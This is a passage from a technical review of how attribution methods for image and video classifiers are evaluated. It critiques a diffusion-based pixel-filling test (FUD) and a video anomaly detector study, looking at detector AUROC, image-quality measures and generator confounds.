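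FUD starts with noise in place of the removed pixels and repeatedly moves the image in the direction

$$\nabla_x \log P(x) - \nabla_x \log P(y \mid x),$$

where $y$ is the predicted class. After every step it restores the kept pixels to their original values. The first term makes the image realistic. The second pushes it away from the predicted class, so that the generator doesn't redraw the object that was removed. Because a classifier's gradient means little on an image of noise, Zhu and colleagues use the second term only in the last 5 percent of the steps. (Their printed pseudocode does the reverse and leaves it out at the end.)

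The second term can shift the draws away from the correct conditional distribution. In the two-feature example, that distribution has a mean of 0.9 for $x_1$ when $x_2 = 1$. If the logarithm of the class probability rises by 1 for each unit of $x_1$, the term lowers the mean to 0.9 − 0.19 = 0.71, although the draws still look ordinary. If $x_1$ duplicates $x_2$, the conditional variance is 0, so the term has no effect and a perfect generator would still restore the removed value.

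Zhu and colleagues used a detector of unfamiliar inputs to check whether the altered images are realistic. The table gives the detector's AUROC, where 0.5 would mean it can't tell altered images from real ones.

| Test | ResNet-50 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Insertion and deletion | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Infidelity | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| ROAD | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| FUD | 0.69 | 0.65 |

FUD did best, but its images are still recognisable as altered. On the ResNet-50, it was only slightly better than ROAD's simple averaging of neighbouring pixels. FUD takes about four seconds per image with 100 diffusion steps.

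The result is also ambiguous because the detector uses the classifier's own scores. It can classify an image as unfamiliar because the image is unrealistic or because the object is gone. A filling that restored the object would easily pass the detector's test.

The measures of image quality have the same problem. Zhu and colleagues report a signal-to-noise ratio of 25.2 for FUD's images, against 10.5 for those of insertion and deletion. But this ratio measures how closely an image matches the original, so a generator that restored every removed pixel would get a perfect score, and every attribution would then look equally good.

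FUD also produces smoother curves. For Integrated Gradients on the ResNet-50, a measure of how steadily the confidence falls (maximum 1) rose from 0.22 to 0.69. A steady fall is reassuring if it comes from the loss of evidence, but the second term could cause some of it, since every removal gives the generator more pixels with which to lower the class score. Zhu and colleagues decided against a version that keeps only the unimportant pixels, partly because the second term might then act like an adversarial attack and lower the score through small changes that remove no real evidence. When few pixels remain fixed, the same could happen in the version they use.

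The method that came first of eleven on insertion came tenth on FUD, and the rank correlation between the two tests, calculated from the reported scores, is −0.02. Zhu and colleagues consider the FUD ranking more trustworthy because the images are more realistic. But they didn't include a random map or a network with known important features, so the experiment doesn't directly show that the FUD ranking is better.

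### Checking the generator itself

*How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* goes further in testing its own generator. It examines programs that look for crimes and accidents in surveillance footage. These detectors take as input a list of numbers that another network has computed from the video, so the study regenerates those numbers instead of the pictures. A graph describes who is in the video, what they do and what happens as a result. The generator adds noise to the numbers, then removes it with part of the graph missing, and the study measures how far the detector's performance falls.

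Performance here is the AUROC in percent, calculated over video frames. On one collection of crime footage, removing the chains of events that lead to an outcome cost six detectors between 4.2 and 6.8 points. The study then tests several other explanations for the drop:

- Regeneration with the complete graph cost at most 0.3 points, so the generator's ordinary errors are too small to explain it.
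- Removing the same number of random parts of the graph changed the performance by between −1.1 and 1.5 points.
- The random removals typically moved the numbers farther from their original values than the targeted ones did, so the size of the change doesn't explain the drop either.

Another experiment shows how a generator can create the effect it is supposed to measure. When training also rewarded the generator for making the targeted versions differ from the original, random removals became harmful too. Targeted removal was then clearly worse than random removal for only one of the six detectors. The study therefore trains its generator only to reconstruct the original numbers.

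However, a similar reward remains in the network that turns the graph into instructions for the generator. Without this reward, targeted and random removals had the same small effect. The study concludes that the reward makes the removal targeted. But the reward also depends on whether a training video is labelled as normal or anomalous, which is the distinction the detectors have to make. Some of the drop could therefore come from label information in the instructions, much as a mask can reveal the class of an image.

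The measured effect also depends heavily on the amount of noise, which determines how much of the original the generator receives. At the standard setting, regenerating the numbers without a graph changed performance by no more than 0.15 points, so the noisy numbers must still contain nearly all the information required for detection. With less noise, the targeted removal lowered performance by about 1 point at most. With more noise, it lowered performance by between 11 and 19 points.
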